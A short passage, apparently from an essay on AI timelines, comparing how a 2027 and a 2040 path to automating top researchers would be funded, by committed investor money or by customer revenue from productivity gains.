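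The two timetables also differ in how much they depend on revenue from AI. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, the money investors have already committed may be enough to reach that point, and the effect on output could come afterwards. If full automation takes until 2040, AI companies will have to fund more than a decade of new chips. Investors might cover losses for a few years, but over that long a period the money would have to come mostly from customers, and therefore from gains in output that do not yet appear in the productivity figures.
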